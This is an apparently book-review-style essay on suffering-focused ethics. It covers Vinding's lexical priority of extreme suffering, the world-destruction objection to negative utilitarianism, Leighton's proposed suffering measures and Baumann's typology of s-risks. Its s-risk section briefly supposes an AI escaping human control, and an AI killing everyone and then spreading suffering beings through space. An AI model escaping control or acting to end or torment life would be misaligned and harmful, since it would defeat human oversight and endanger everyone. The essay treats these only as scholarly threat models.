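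Anger is an imperfect parallel to pain because it is directed at someone else and usually involves a belief, which may be false, that he has done wrong. Pain seems bad in itself, and we can think that a watchman should stay awake while agreeing that his exhaustion is bad. So the first premise may still hold if it means only that suffering is always bad in one respect. But anger shows that a feeling can seem to justify itself and still be wrong, which is a difficulty for a view whose final evidence is how something feels.

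### Why should one person's pain give another a reason?

Vinding argues that if my agony gives me a reason to end it, it also gives you a reason to care. He says that a fact about my mind is as real for you as any other fact, and that treating the same kind of pain as bad in me but not in you is like saying that two plus two makes four only for some people.

Vinding also questions the boundary between persons. Suppose John is in agony and reaches for a painkiller. It will take effect only later, so it can help only his future self, whose feelings are no more present to him now than a stranger's. If John still has reason to help his future self, Vinding argues, he has the same reason to help anyone else who will suffer. In another example, surgeons separate the two halves of a brain, creating two minds in one skull. It seems implausible that the left half would then have less reason to spare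 the right half pain. But if the cut makes no difference, Vinding asks, why should it matter that other brains are in other skulls?

Those who disagree can say that John has a special reason to look after his later self, who will inherit his memories, plans and commitments. Vinding thinks such ties have practical importance but don't make anyone's suffering matter more in itself. Anyone who holds that like cases deserve like treatment can accept this, even if they reject moral realism and his theory of persons.

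### Does extreme suffering outrank everything else?

Vinding admits that the second premise is harder to establish. For happiness, he relies on his earlier arguments and adds that people can be extremely happy without being at all tempted to claim that their happiness deserves priority over everything, whereas people in extreme suffering always find their suffering immensely important. For other goods, he imagines two rooms. In one, the greatest scientists who will ever live are making discoveries, which we are to value only for their own sake. In the other, someone is burning alive and will keep burning until the research stops. He thinks we should stop the scientists at once, however fast they are working.

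Most people would probably agree, but useless knowledge is easy to outweigh. Far more readers would hesitate if the research room contained a billion people whose lives would be cut short without pain unless the fire kept burning. The claim that extreme suffering outranks everything else is also a comparison, so nobody can confirm it by experiencing only one side. A person in agony learns how bad agony is, but not how good the best lives are or what a trillion lesser pains add up to. So even if direct experience confirms the first premise, the second needs the support of ordinary moral arguments, like those about the roller coaster and the scientists.

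### Does believing in moral facts make people more generous?

Vinding thinks moral realism matters in practice, because people who consider morality subjective can easily switch to another view when theirs becomes demanding. He cites *Moral realism as moral motivation* (Young and Durwin, 2012), which reports an experiment on whether reminding people of moral realism makes them give more. Durwin stood near subway stations in greater Boston and collected for a charity that helps poor children. Durwin first asked some passers-by a leading question that favoured realism: whether some things are just right or wrong wherever you come from. Others got a leading question that favoured antirealism: whether culture and upbringing shape our values, so that moral questions have no absolute right answers. A control group got neither question. All but one of the people who were asked a question agreed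 with it.

Of the 138 people who stopped, those who heard the realist question were twice as likely to donate as the others. The test statistics correspond to 23 donors of 46 people in the realist group, 11 of 47 in the control group and 11 of 45 in the antirealist group. Durwin knew the hypothesis and might have been more persuasive with some people than with others, but Young and Durwin report that canvassers who did not know it found the same basic pattern.

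They also ran an online version, in which 191 people said how much of a hypothetical $20 they would give to a charity of their choice. The averages were $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after the antirealist one and $6.17 after a question about online research. The share who would give something did not differ significantly between the groups, though it was lowest in the realist group, at 59 out of 74.

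*Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, a review of work on whether ordinary people consider morality objective, lists this result beside Rai and Holyoak's finding that people primed with objectivism cheated less. But brief moral reminders have a poor record. Young and Durwin cite as a precedent an experiment in which people cheated less after recalling the Ten Commandments. When other researchers repeated that experiment 25 times, with 5,786 participants in total, the reminder had no observable effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*.

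The Boston result supports Vinding's point only weakly. Being asked one question on a street corner is very different from holding a settled philosophical belief, and people asked the antirealist question were no less generous than people asked no question. Young and Durwin also chose a cause that hardly anyone objects to, and they mention earlier suggestions that realism may encourage violence by people who are sure they are right. Vinding says realism's possible benefits only give him a further reason to explain his view, and he does not treat the experiment as evidence that realism is true.

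### A threshold at 90

Vinding's principle gives unendurable suffering "lexical priority", which means that lesser suffering matters only when two options are equal in unendurable suffering. A dictionary orders words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same.

To see how this works, grade suffering from 1 to 100 and suppose that it becomes unendurable at 90. We can describe any outcome by two numbers, the expected number of people at 90 or above and the expected number below:

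- one person at 90: (1, 0)
- a trillion people at 89: (0, 1,000,000,000,000)
- a one-in-a-billion chance that one person reaches 90: (0.000000001, 0)

We compare the first numbers and look at the second only if the first are equal. If we can prevent only one of these outcomes, we must save the one person at 90 and leave the trillion at 89. We must also leave the trillion if we could instead remove the one-in-a-billion risk, because one in a billion is still greater than zero.

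Vinding accepts the theoretical version of the first verdict. He writes that a split second of unendurable suffering is worse than any duration of endurable suffering, because the sufferers themselves judge only unendurable suffering to be beyond compensation. The verdict about the tiny risk follows if we also accept his recommendation to reduce unendurable suffering "in expectation". That verdict is a form of fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous outcome decide what one should do. Here the outcome involves only one person, and it counts as enormous only because unendurable suffering ranks above any amount of endurable suffering. One could avoid the verdict by ignoring very small probabilities, but that would require another threshold.

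Vinding points out that in the real world intense suffering fluctuates, and people who can bear it now may not be able to later. Suppose each of the trillion has a one-in-a-billion chance of slipping from 89 to 90. We can then expect a thousand of them to do so, and we should help the trillion after all. This is the right answer, but the reason is strange, because the misery of the other 999,999,999,000 people plays no part in it. And since almost anything we do slightly changes the odds of extreme suffering somewhere, the first numbers would hardly ever be exactly equal, so lesser suffering would hardly ever count for its own sake.

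Someone who considered one person at 90 as bad as a million people at 89 would avoid these results. They would help the trillion directly and pay almost no attention to the tiny risk, but they would still agree with Vinding on most ordinary decisions. Vinding notes that even a classical utilitarian may agree with him in practice if they think extreme suffering is bad enough.

### How could one more degree matter so much?

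Critics of lexical priority usually argue against it with a sequence of cases. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, adapts one from Brian Tomasik. It starts with a day of burning at 500 degrees Celsius. Ten days at 490 degrees seem worse, a hundred days at 480 seem worse again, and so on up to 10⁴⁵ days at 50 degrees. If every step makes things worse, then enough time at an uncomfortable temperature is worse than a day of burning, and preventing extreme suffering can't have absolute priority.

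Vinding replies that temperature is the wrong measure. Someone who spent 10⁴⁵ days at 50 degrees would almost certainly find it unbearable at some point. That case does not show that an immense number of separate, mildly uncomfortable moments is worse than a day of burning. But Vinding needs another answer if we repeat the argument with grades of felt suffering, as in the example of 89 and 90.

In the book, Vinding argues by analogy with physics that a slightly stronger stimulus might produce suffering that is different in kind. A spring stretched slightly too far breaks, and its pull drops to zero. An atom jumps from one energy level to another with nothing in between. The 2021 reviewer objected that we understand why springs break and atoms jump but know of no such mechanism for suffering. That may change, and a brain could well have tipping points. The more serious problem is that these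 jumps are finite. The spring loses a definite amount of force, and several small changes in energy can add up to one large one. A sudden increase in suffering would show that suffering of intensity 90 is much worse than suffering of intensity 89, but not that it is worse than any amount of suffering at 89.

Vinding's better comparison is with a step of this kind that most people already accept, from feeling neutral to feeling slightly bad. No number of neutral moments adds up to a single bad one. But neutral moments aren't bad at all, whereas suffering at 89 is already very bad. In a later essay, *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (2022), Vinding suggests that unbearable suffering might likewise introduce a new dimension of badness. For example, if a second brain circuit became active only in severe pain, activity in that circuit would go from nothing to something.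 He offers this as a model of how a threshold could work, without claiming that brains are built this way.

A threshold based on consent has its own problem when two people feel equally intense pain but only one, thanks to years of meditation, can still consent to it. Only the other person's suffering then has absolute priority. In a footnote, Vinding says that the ability to consent affects how an experience feels and may work like a net that contains its badness. If he is right, the two people are not suffering equally.

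### Thresholds without an abrupt break

In *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, Vinding (2020) also tries to do without a sudden step, using a result by the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Suppose three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. Enough stubbed toes can be worse than one second of torment, enough one-second episodes worse than one of two seconds, and enough two-second episodes worse than one of three. Avoiding three seconds of torment still has absolute priority over avoiding stubbed toes, even though there is no such priority between any two neighbours in the sequence.

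Suppose each second of torment counts as one unit of badness, and stubbed toes add up to a total that approaches 2.5 units but never reaches it. Enough stubbed toes are then worse than two seconds of torment, but no number of them is worse than three seconds. This also means that after very many stubbed toes, another one makes the world hardly any worse, although it hurts its victim as much as the first did. Vinding answers that another stubbed toe could always count the same when we compare it with other stubbed toes, and count for less and less only when we compare it with torment. This is coherent, but it makes the badness of a pain depend on what we compare it with.

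Vinding prefers to let lexical priority come in degrees. In one model he describes, each level of suffering is lexically worse than the next one down to a degree of only 0.01. The degree rises to 0.05 over five steps, 0.1 over ten, and 1 over a hundred, so torment has complete priority over mild discomfort but hardly any over suffering that is almost as bad. This fits what many people think better than a sharp line at 90 does, but it leaves open how a hundredth of an absolute priority should affect our choices. If the figure expresses how likely we think it is that 90 has absolute priority over 89, and we choose by expected value, then even a 1 percent chance of absolute priority will outweigh any number of people at 89. To avoid this, Vinding would need a different decision rule.

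Vinding is more persuasive when he argues against the alternative view, that enough mild pains can outweigh an extreme one. A hundred people with one dollar each have as much money in total as one person with a hundred dollars, but a pain rated 100 on a questionnaire is not the sum of a hundred pains rated 1. Vinding credits this point to Leighton's book, which was then still forthcoming. To claim that enough mild headaches would be worse than a day of torture, we must assume that we can measure all suffering in the same units and add it up across people. Many would find that claim harder to believe than lexical priority. There is therefore a respectable case for ranking torture as worse than any number of headaches, but a much weaker one for ranking a pain rated 90 as worse than any number of pains rated 89.

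### Leighton's reconciliation and his measures of suffering

In *From Ethics to Action*, the last chapter of *The Tango of Ethics*, Leighton (2023) also believes that nothing justifies extreme suffering, but he worries more than Vinding does in these chapters about how anyone can live with that belief. Strict utilitarian reasoning clashes with our wish to go on living and our reluctance to cause harm knowingly, and he thinks that applying it rigidly would make the world seem absurd. He also sees a practical reason to respect these intuitions, because overriding them makes people feel frustrated and unjustly treated. This is itself a form of suffering, and it can lead to conflict and much worse suffering.

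This makes Leighton's position easier to live by than a bare lexical ranking. But to the extent that it rests on the practical reason, our wish to live well counts only because overriding it causes frustration or conflict, and someone who could override it without causing either would have no reason to hold back. Leighton admits that his metaphor of a tango may look like a refusal to commit. He firmly holds that existence does not justify extreme suffering, but adds that since we do exist, we have to dance, and may enjoy some of it.

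He also wants governments to measure suffering directly. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as less. Leighton objects that this makes saving a 40-year-old worth more than saving a 60-year-old, and saving a healthy athlete worth more than saving someone of the same age with diabetes. Severe suffering appears only as a reduction in the value of a life. He argues that if one added up QALYs across a population, having more people alive to endure severe suffering could even make up for it, though he concedes that this criticism applies more to theory than to common practice.

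The disability-adjusted life year, which the World Health Organization uses, counts health lost instead of health gained. Its weights are supposed to run up to 1, but Leighton says the averages level off at about 0.6 or 0.7 even for some of the most disabling conditions. Conditions that cause agony but let patients function most of the time get weights that hardly reflect how bad they are. Researchers also set these weights by asking healthy people to compare illnesses they have never had. And if a patient commits suicide to escape pain, the years lost through death can count for more than the pain.

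Leighton proposes using three measures side by side. Years Lived with Suffering would cover suffering of every degree, Years Lived with Severe Suffering only suffering at about 7 out of 10 and above, and Days Lived with Extreme Suffering only that at about 9 and above. Counting extreme suffering in days would make short episodes visible.

Suppose a health service can afford only one of two programmes. The first would raise the quality of life of 1,000 people with a mild chronic illness from 0.8 to 0.9 for a year. The second would spare 100 people with cluster headaches 73 days of extreme pain each, a fifth of a year, and raise their quality of life on those days from 0.4 to 0.9.

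| Measure | Mild illness programme | Cluster headache programme |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs gained | 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 | 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 |
| Days of extreme suffering prevented | 0 | 100 × 73 = 7,300 |

The mild illness programme gains ten times as many QALYs as the headache programme. Even if we scored days of extreme pain at 0 and days without it at 1, the headache programme would gain only 20 QALYs. But only the headache programme reduces the number of days people spend in extreme suffering.

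Someone who gave extreme suffering lexical priority would look only at the bottom row. Leighton does not ask officials to do that. He says the aim is to make the worst suffering more visible and have it treated with due urgency, without a major shift of resources away from patients who suffer moderately. Officials would still have to decide how many QALYs to give up for each day of agony prevented. His cut-offs also raise the problem of 89 and 90 again. A day at 8.9 would not count as extreme, though it would appear in the figures for severe suffering.

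## How does Vinding answer the objections to his view?

The best-known objection to minimising suffering is that it would justify killing everyone, since the surest way to end suffering is to end life. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces the objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own view that no amount of good can make up for some evils. R. N. Smart published an English version three years later, and philosophers have repeated it ever since.

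### The case that Vinding has to answer

The philosopher Toby Ord wrote *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) for friends in effective altruism who had come to hold such views. He says a consistent negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even violently, because the violence would cause little suffering compared with everyday life. Most of us want humanity to continue because we find something good in it, but someone who cares only about minimising suffering cannot give that reason.

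Ord also considers individual deaths. Many negative utilitarians think the average human life contains more bad than good. If so, he argues, your mother's death is roughly as good as ridding her of all suffering and letting her live on in bliss, and the best health service is usually the one that saves the fewest lives. Her family's grief hardly changes this, because they would grieve whenever she died.

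Vinding's own principle is open to a particularly strong form of the objection, because it gives preventing extreme suffering priority over everything else. In a world where billions of people flourish, it would seem to require painlessly ending all life if that were the only way to prevent one person from someday suffering unbearably for a minute.

Vinding accepts that in theory it would be right to push a button that ended sentient life if the alternative were for life to continue with its extreme suffering, though he says it could be better still to remove that suffering and let life go on. He asks anyone inclined to call this absurd to picture the being who is suffering most right now, and to consider whether they would push a button to create a world with such suffering. If they would hesitate, he says, they should also hesitate to call ending such a world absurd. However, people in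 an existing world have plans and want to go on living, which is a reason against ending it but not against declining to create it. Vinding himself says he does not treat ending a world and declining to create one as morally equivalent.

### Duties not to kill

Many people who put suffering first also believe in a duty not to kill. Jamie Mayerfeld thinks no amount of bliss could justify allowing one being's lifelong torture, yet he is sure it would be wrong to destroy sentient life, even painlessly. Clark Wolf thinks a duty not to kill might override the duty to relieve suffering. Daniel Breyer, a scholar of Buddhism, compares someone who wants to end suffering to an oncologist who wants to rid her patients of cancer but would not succeed by killing them.

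In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”*, Vinding responds to Ord, who says he will attack only negative utilitarianism's unequal weighing of suffering and happiness, not its utilitarian part. Vinding argues that unequal weighing does not by itself imply that anyone should destroy the world. That follows only if we also assume that nothing besides the outcome can make an act wrong, which belongs to the utilitarian part.

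This reply defends suffering-focused ethics as a family of views, but it is a much weaker defense of Vinding's own principle. If preventing extreme suffering takes priority over everything else, it also takes priority over the duty not to kill, which could then only decide between options that are equally good at preventing extreme suffering. Mayerfeld can refuse to push the button because he lets that duty override the aim of reducing suffering. Vinding would have to give up absolute priority to refuse for the same reason.

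### Practical reasons against violence

Vinding also gives practical reasons against trying to end all life. Nobody has a button that would do it, and he thinks any real attempt would probably fail and leave behind a less stable and less compassionate world. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering and nobody would be left to help them. Another species might later build a civilisation on Earth, or a civilisation from elsewhere might settle our region of space, and either might cause more suffering than we would. Vinding grants some chance that ending all life would be best, but says the same is true on any plausible view that judges acts by their consequences.

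He also quotes an anonymous guide to negative utilitarianism, which argues that an empty future is only slightly better than a decent one, whereas a terrible future is far worse than either. Suppose an empty future contains no suffering, a decent one contains 1 unit and a terrible one contains 1,000. Replacing a decent future with an empty one would prevent 1 unit of suffering. Shifting one percentage point of probability from a terrible future to a decent one would prevent about 10 units in expectation. People with very different values would also help make a terrible future less likely, but they would fight an attempt to replace a decent future with an empty one.

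Vinding makes a similar argument about individual deaths. People who die early can no longer prevent anyone's suffering, and they leave others to mourn. He cites a study which found that parents who had lost a child were still more depressed than comparable parents an average of 18 years after the death. But he concedes in a footnote that, if we consider only the person's own interests, views like his imply that going on living is bad, because it carries a risk of extreme suffering.

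Ord anticipated this kind of reply, writing that even if the side effects of murder always made it wrong, a negative utilitarian would still have to believe that it was great for the victim. The practical reasons explain why other people need your mother alive, but not why killing her wrongs her. Knutsson and Vinding offer a better answer, which is that death can harm people by cutting short their projects or frustrating their wish to live. Someone can believe this without thinking that anything is positively good, but they must then count things other than felt suffering as bad.

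### Do classical utilitarians have the same problem?

Finally, Vinding replies that classical utilitarianism has an even worse implication. A classical utilitarian would have to push a button that tortured every sentient being for decades, then destroyed our world and created a new one, if the new world contained enough pleasure. Vinding also borrows an example from David Pearce, in which a world's happiness and suffering cancel out exactly. A classical utilitarian would have to destroy that world to prevent one more pinprick.

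Knutsson compares traditional and negative utilitarianism using a case in which the world has become a paradise without suffering, and someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who are slightly better off. A traditional utilitarian must approve, while a negative utilitarian has no reason to. Knutsson finds this killing harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering, because we already accept some killing that prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. These examples give limited support, because the injured animal is better off dead and the attacker is a threat to others, whereas most people who would die if the world were destroyed are innocent and want to live.

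Some utilitarians reply that such killing would never be the best option in real life. Knutsson thinks negative utilitarians are about as justified in saying this. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and killing everyone with pathogens would be extremely difficult. An artificial intelligence might succeed, but it might then spread through space and create vast numbers of beings who could suffer. That gives a negative utilitarian a strong reason not to try, whereas a traditional utilitarian who was confident that the new beings would be happy might have a reason to go ahead.

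Knutsson concludes only that the objection gives us no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. This counts against Ord to the extent that he is sympathetic to utilitarianism. But both theories still have the same problem, and someone who thinks it wrong to kill innocent people whatever the consequences can reject both.

Vinding suggests that even people who want only to minimise suffering should adopt a firm rule against trying to destroy the world. Knutsson finds such replies unsatisfactory for either theory. If killing everyone would be right in some case under the theory, adopting a useful rule doesn't make it wrong. A rule that is best for most people may not be best for a president or a dictator. And if we should ever set our rules aside and calculate, we should surely do so when the stakes are this high.

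### Acting under uncertainty

Vinding devotes chapters 9 and 10 largely to why people who want to minimise suffering should be cautious and cooperative. He argues that almost any plan to reduce suffering has many considerations for and against it, and that weighing them slightly differently can make the best-looking plan look terrible. He adds that people handle such doubts badly, citing a 2019 study in which participants considered two plausible explanations, one likelier than the other. They agreed that the less likely one deserved some weight, but ignored it when they made predictions.

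Vinding concludes that we should avoid drastic action, and that learning more may be the best thing we can do. He also thinks we have more to lose than to gain from trying to change people's values. Most people already agree that suffering is bad, so he puts humanity's values perhaps 30 degrees, rather than 180, away from the goal of reducing suffering. If advocates seem extreme, they may drive away people who already agree with much of what they say.

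Uncertainty is also a reason to keep to firm principles such as honesty and non-violence. Vinding quotes Mayerfeld's warning that people who treat these as rules of thumb will break them whenever their calculations favour it, and that self-interest may distort the calculations even when they are sincere. This partly answers Knutsson's point about the dictator, who may be the person whose calculations we should trust least. It gives us reason to doubt that a dictator has correctly identified a case where killing everyone is best, but Knutsson's objection is that the killing would still be right in such a case according to the theory.

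Vinding says less about moral uncertainty, doubt about which moral view is true. He accepts that he may be wrong about ethics, but points out that he could be underestimating the importance of suffering as easily as overestimating it. He thinks we should be guided most by the views we have most reason to accept. He could have made more of this doubt, because someone who sees even a modest chance that killing is always wrong, or that future happiness matters enormously, has a strong reason not to do something as irreversible as ending all life.

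### Cooperating with people who disagree

Vinding illustrates the gains from cooperation with a Republican and a Democrat who each plan to give $1,000 to their own party. Suppose each scores a $1,000 donation at +10 if it goes to their own party, −10 if it goes to the other party, and +4 if it goes to a charity they both like. If both give to their parties, the total is worth 10 − 10 = 0 to each, but if they agree to give to the charity instead, it is worth 4 + 4 = 8. Vinding thinks people who disagree about the value of happiness can make similar bargains, since nearly everyone wants to avoid the worst futures. But he notes that onlookers may think people who bargain this way are selling out their principles and trust them less.

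He also cites simulations of a repeated game called the prisoner's dilemma. In any single round a player does better by exploiting the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they exploit each other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod found that the most successful strategy was to start by cooperating and then respond in kind. When players sometimes made mistakes, a more generous strategy that overlooked a tenth of the other player's offences did better.

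These results hold only if there is another round. Someone who destroyed the world would face no retaliation and need no partners afterwards. The obvious reply is that the attempt would probably fail, so there would be another round. Knutsson also describes a more speculative reply. If the universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason as you do, your decision to kill for your values is evidence that others will do terrible things for theirs. This second reply works only under a disputed theory of decision, in which we count what our choices indicate about others as well as what they cause.

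Vinding thus has good reasons to expect that careful people who accept his view will not turn to violence, but he cannot guarantee that everyone who accepts it will be careful. He says some people may draw naive conclusions from any moral view, and that views which give suffering little weight are probably more dangerous. When readers questioned him in 2020, he added that suffering-focused effective altruists are unusually cooperative compared with others who share their values, and that excluding them would remove a moderating influence. He offered no evidence for this, but it is a plausible reason to keep talking to them.

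### Potato chips and the worst off

Another objection, which Vinding adapts from Katja Grace, is that suffering seems overwhelmingly important only while we are in it. Someone eating potato chips may also stop caring for a moment about their health or their figure, but we don't conclude that chips matter more than health. According to the objection, we have no more reason to trust the judgement of someone in pain.

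Vinding replies that people care about suffering even when they feel fine. When the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked more than 14,000 people what a future civilisation should aim for, the most popular answer was minimising suffering, ahead of maximising positive experiences. He also draws on research by the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who found that wanting something and liking it depend on different brain circuits. People may go on eating chips they barely enjoy, but intense suffering feels as bad as the sufferer's behaviour suggests. On reflection, most of us also disown the craving for chips but not the wish to escape agony.

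This is a good answer to the comparison with chips. But if the two cases differ because of reflection, the argument depends on what people think of suffering on reflection, and the survey shows only that many consider it very important. Vinding admits that respondents may have had other reasons for their choice, such as believing that suffering can be more intense than happiness or is easier to cause.

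A further objection is that we care about suffering only because we care about people who are badly off. Prioritarianism is the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. Ord proposes a test in which you can either spare a very happy and fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. If you would choose to help the wretched person, or are much less sure than usual, concern for the worst off explains at least part of your reaction.

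Vinding answers with a different test, in which we could torture someone who is otherwise well off to make some badly off people happier, without relieving any of their suffering. He stipulates that these people have already endured even more extreme suffering, so the torture would not make its victim the worst off. If priority for the worst off were the only consideration, the torture would be right as long as it produced enough happiness. Vinding doubts that most prioritarians would approve of it.

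Some of our resistance to the torture comes from our being the ones to inflict it, but Vinding's example still suggests that extreme suffering matters for its own sake. Both tests may be sound, since Ord's concerns minor suffering and Vinding's concerns torture. Together they suggest that severe suffering has special importance but mild suffering may not. That fits Vinding's principle about extreme suffering better than his broader claim that relieving any suffering should come before adding happiness.

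### Why people might neglect suffering

In chapter 7, Vinding looks for psychological reasons why people might resist his view. He thinks we can be biased about values as well as facts, for example if we dismiss a moral view because it is unpopular but would accept it after proper reflection. One such bias is omission bias, which also appears in his hundred-dollar argument. He also thinks that we avoid thinking about suffering because doing so is painful, and that evolution gave us a strong drive to keep existing almost no matter what.

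Some of his evidence comes from experiments, including one from 1966 in which Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons had people watch an actor who appeared to be getting painful electric shocks. When the observers could do nothing to stop the shocks, they tended to think less of the victim. Lerner and Simmons suggested that this was partly because the observers wanted to keep believing the world is fair. The experiment supports the claim that helplessness can make us callous towards a particular victim, but it is weaker evidence that we give too little weight to suffering in general.

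In a pilot study by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, students' phones vibrated at random times, and the students said whether they would be willing to relive the moment just before. On average they said no 72 percent of the time. Metzinger suspects that we hide from ourselves how unpleasant most of our moments are, though he admits that the result cannot count as significant. Many of the refusals also have a simpler explanation, since a person may not want to sit through the same bus ride or film twice, even if there was nothing bad about it the first time.

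Vinding cites research by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) as evidence of what he calls "proportion bias". People feel more compelled to help ten victims out of twenty than ten out of a hundred. Baumann (2020), in an essay on whether to give s-risks priority, applies this to the future. Reducing suffering from 10 units to 0 feels more worthwhile than reducing it from 100 to 90, though both prevent 10 units. Vinding thinks the same bias makes it too tempting to end all suffering in a fairly good future when we could prevent much more in a terrible one. This is the easiest bias in the chapter to establish as an error, because anyone who cares about the number of victims can see that it is ten in both cases.

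### Do the biases cut both ways?

An early reviewer of the first half of the book found many of these biases unpersuasive. The reviewer thought some of them could equally well count against Vinding's side, and complained that he had mostly failed to look for biases that favour it. That complaint is too strong, because Vinding ends the chapter with a section on such biases, but the reviewer was right that several of the others could count against either side.

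| Bias | How it may lead people to neglect suffering | How it may lead people to overrate Vinding's case |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring evidence for what we and our friends already believe | Most people never examine arguments for putting suffering first | People whose friends all put suffering first may dismiss objections |
| Misjudging the odds of good and bad outcomes | Optimists underestimate future catastrophes | Pessimists overestimate them |
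| Failing to feel the difference between large numbers | A million victims move us little more than a thousand | A billion happy lives move us little more than a million |
| Overestimating our control over events | No obvious effect | People may think they can do more about distant futures than they can |

Ord relies on our insensitivity to large numbers when he discusses whether the happiness of seven billion people could outweigh the horrors of Auschwitz. He distrusts his own intuition because one million and one billion feel much the same to him. Vinding uses the same insensitivity to argue that we underestimate mass suffering. Both are right that we cannot feel such numbers, so this insensitivity doesn't favor either man's position.

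Vinding argues that the biases against his view are more common and more powerful than the biases in favor of it. Few people put suffering first, so few have friends who encourage them to. Wishful thinking hardly ever leads anyone to believe that extreme suffering outranks everything else, because nobody wants that to be true. He also says that most people are too optimistic and pessimism is mainly a bias of people with depression. As an example, he reports that 58 percent of American adults think most farmed animals are treated well, although about 99 percent of those animals live on factory farms.

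Baumann is less sure than Vinding. He lists optimism as a possible reason people underestimate future catastrophes, but adds that pessimism bias also exists and that the overall direction of the bias is unclear. Baumann is writing about forecasts, whereas Vinding notes that even a pessimist may underestimate how bad suffering is when it happens. But Vinding's case for acting on future suffering also depends on forecasts, so Baumann's doubt matters for it too.

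Vinding's comparison is also about the general public, whereas each reader needs to know which biases affect them. Someone who works for an organisation devoted to reducing suffering, and whose friends do too, faces much the same social pressure as other people, but in the opposite direction. Vinding suggests that readers consider the claim that extreme suffering deserves the highest priority, and notice whether they react like an impartial scientist or a loyal party member. He says his own mind is still partisan against the claim in many ways. People who already accept it could try the same exercise with the claim that enough happiness can outweigh agony.

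## What counts as an s-risk?

The moral arguments so far apply as much to a patient in pain today as to beings who may live in a million years. Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* is about a narrower class of cases. He defines s-risks as scenarios that involve "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, quotes this definition and suggests picturing a world that is as terrible as possible, then one that is slightly less terrible because somewhat fewer beings suffer or their torment is less severe. The second world would still be an s-risk. A future that also contains many fortunate lives would count too, as long as the severe suffering in it is vast, so Vinding's population of 10³² counts because of its tormented minority.

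Writers disagree about what to compare the suffering with. In *A typology of s-risks*, which he updated in the year of the book, Baumann (2018) says the suffering must exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude, or at least thousands of times over. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, keeps an older definition that requires the suffering to be significant relative to all the suffering we should expect in the future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares it with all suffering in human history.

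An event can be an s-risk by one of these definitions but not the other. One that caused a thousand times as much suffering as Earth has seen so far would be an s-risk by the book's definition. But if we already expect the future to contain a million times as much suffering as Earth has seen, the event may not be an s-risk by the older definition, because it would add only a tenth of a percent to what we expect.

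### Existential risks and dystopias

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) gives examples of futures that would count as existential risks, s-risks, both or neither. An artificial intelligence that escaped human control could be both, since it might end humanity's prospects and also create vast numbers of suffering minds. An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe without any suffering. A thriving civilisation could be an s-risk but not an existential risk if it relied on "suffering subroutines", parts of computer programs that work enough like the pain processes in our brains to feel pain. Its citizens might never know about this suffering.

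Baumann notes that whether that civilisation has fulfilled its potential depends on one's values. Someone who thinks a cosmic future is worth having only if it contains no severe suffering will count every s-risk as an existential risk too. Daniel called s-risks "the worst existential risks" because he defined them as having the largest possible scope and severity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also treats them as a special class of existential risk. The separate term is still useful, because an effort that only keeps humanity alive would prevent the empty universe but do nothing about the suffering subroutines.

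Many dystopias are not s-risks. Rozas cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where drugs and conditioning keep most citizens content, so there is little suffering. A brutal police state would cause a lot of suffering, but not an astronomical amount unless it spread far beyond Earth or lasted for an immensely long time.

### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

Baumann sorts s-risks by what causes them. An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way to achieve a goal causes suffering that nobody wants for its own sake. Factory farming works like this on a smaller scale, because people want cheap meat and the cheapest way to produce it makes animals miserable. In his essay, Baumann imagines how something similar could happen with software. Animals evolved to learn partly through pain, so developers might find that artificial systems also learn faster from negative signals, and sufficiently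 complex systems might suffer from them. An advanced AI might simulate huge numbers of people to predict how others will behave. People might also put sentient characters into violent games for entertainment, as the Romans did with gladiators.

In an agential s-risk, someone causes the suffering on purpose. Rozas gives the example of a dictator who enjoys inflicting astronomical amounts of pain. Baumann adds hatred between groups and the desire for revenge, and points out that war tends to make all of these worse. During a war, one side might also threaten to create enormous suffering to make the other yield.

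A cheap, painless substitute could end many incidental s-risks, as cultured meat may one day replace factory farming, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to cause pain. Baumann sees some merit in the common argument that the future will be good because technology will make suffering easier to avoid, but he says it doesn't apply to malice or escalating conflict.

Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Most sentient beings on Earth are wild animals, and they face hunger, disease, injury and predators. If life of this kind were common on other planets, the total suffering would be astronomical. If people carried wildlife to other planets while making them habitable, Baumann would call the animals' suffering an incidental s-risk, because a human project would have caused it. He worries least about natural s-risks because nobody has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect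 a new natural source of suffering on this scale. He concedes that "risk" may be the wrong word for suffering that is already happening, but uses it to mean the possibility that we will fail to reduce such suffering when we could.

Baumann also distinguishes known s-risks, which we can already conceive of, from unknown ones. Medieval scholars could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb, and Baumann thinks his examples might account for only a small fraction of s-risks. He keeps them brief because people tend to treat a vivid example as more typical than it is. This approach is sensible, but including unknown s-risks makes the category hard to argue against, because showing that every scenario on his list is far-fetched would not rule out the ones nobody has thought of.

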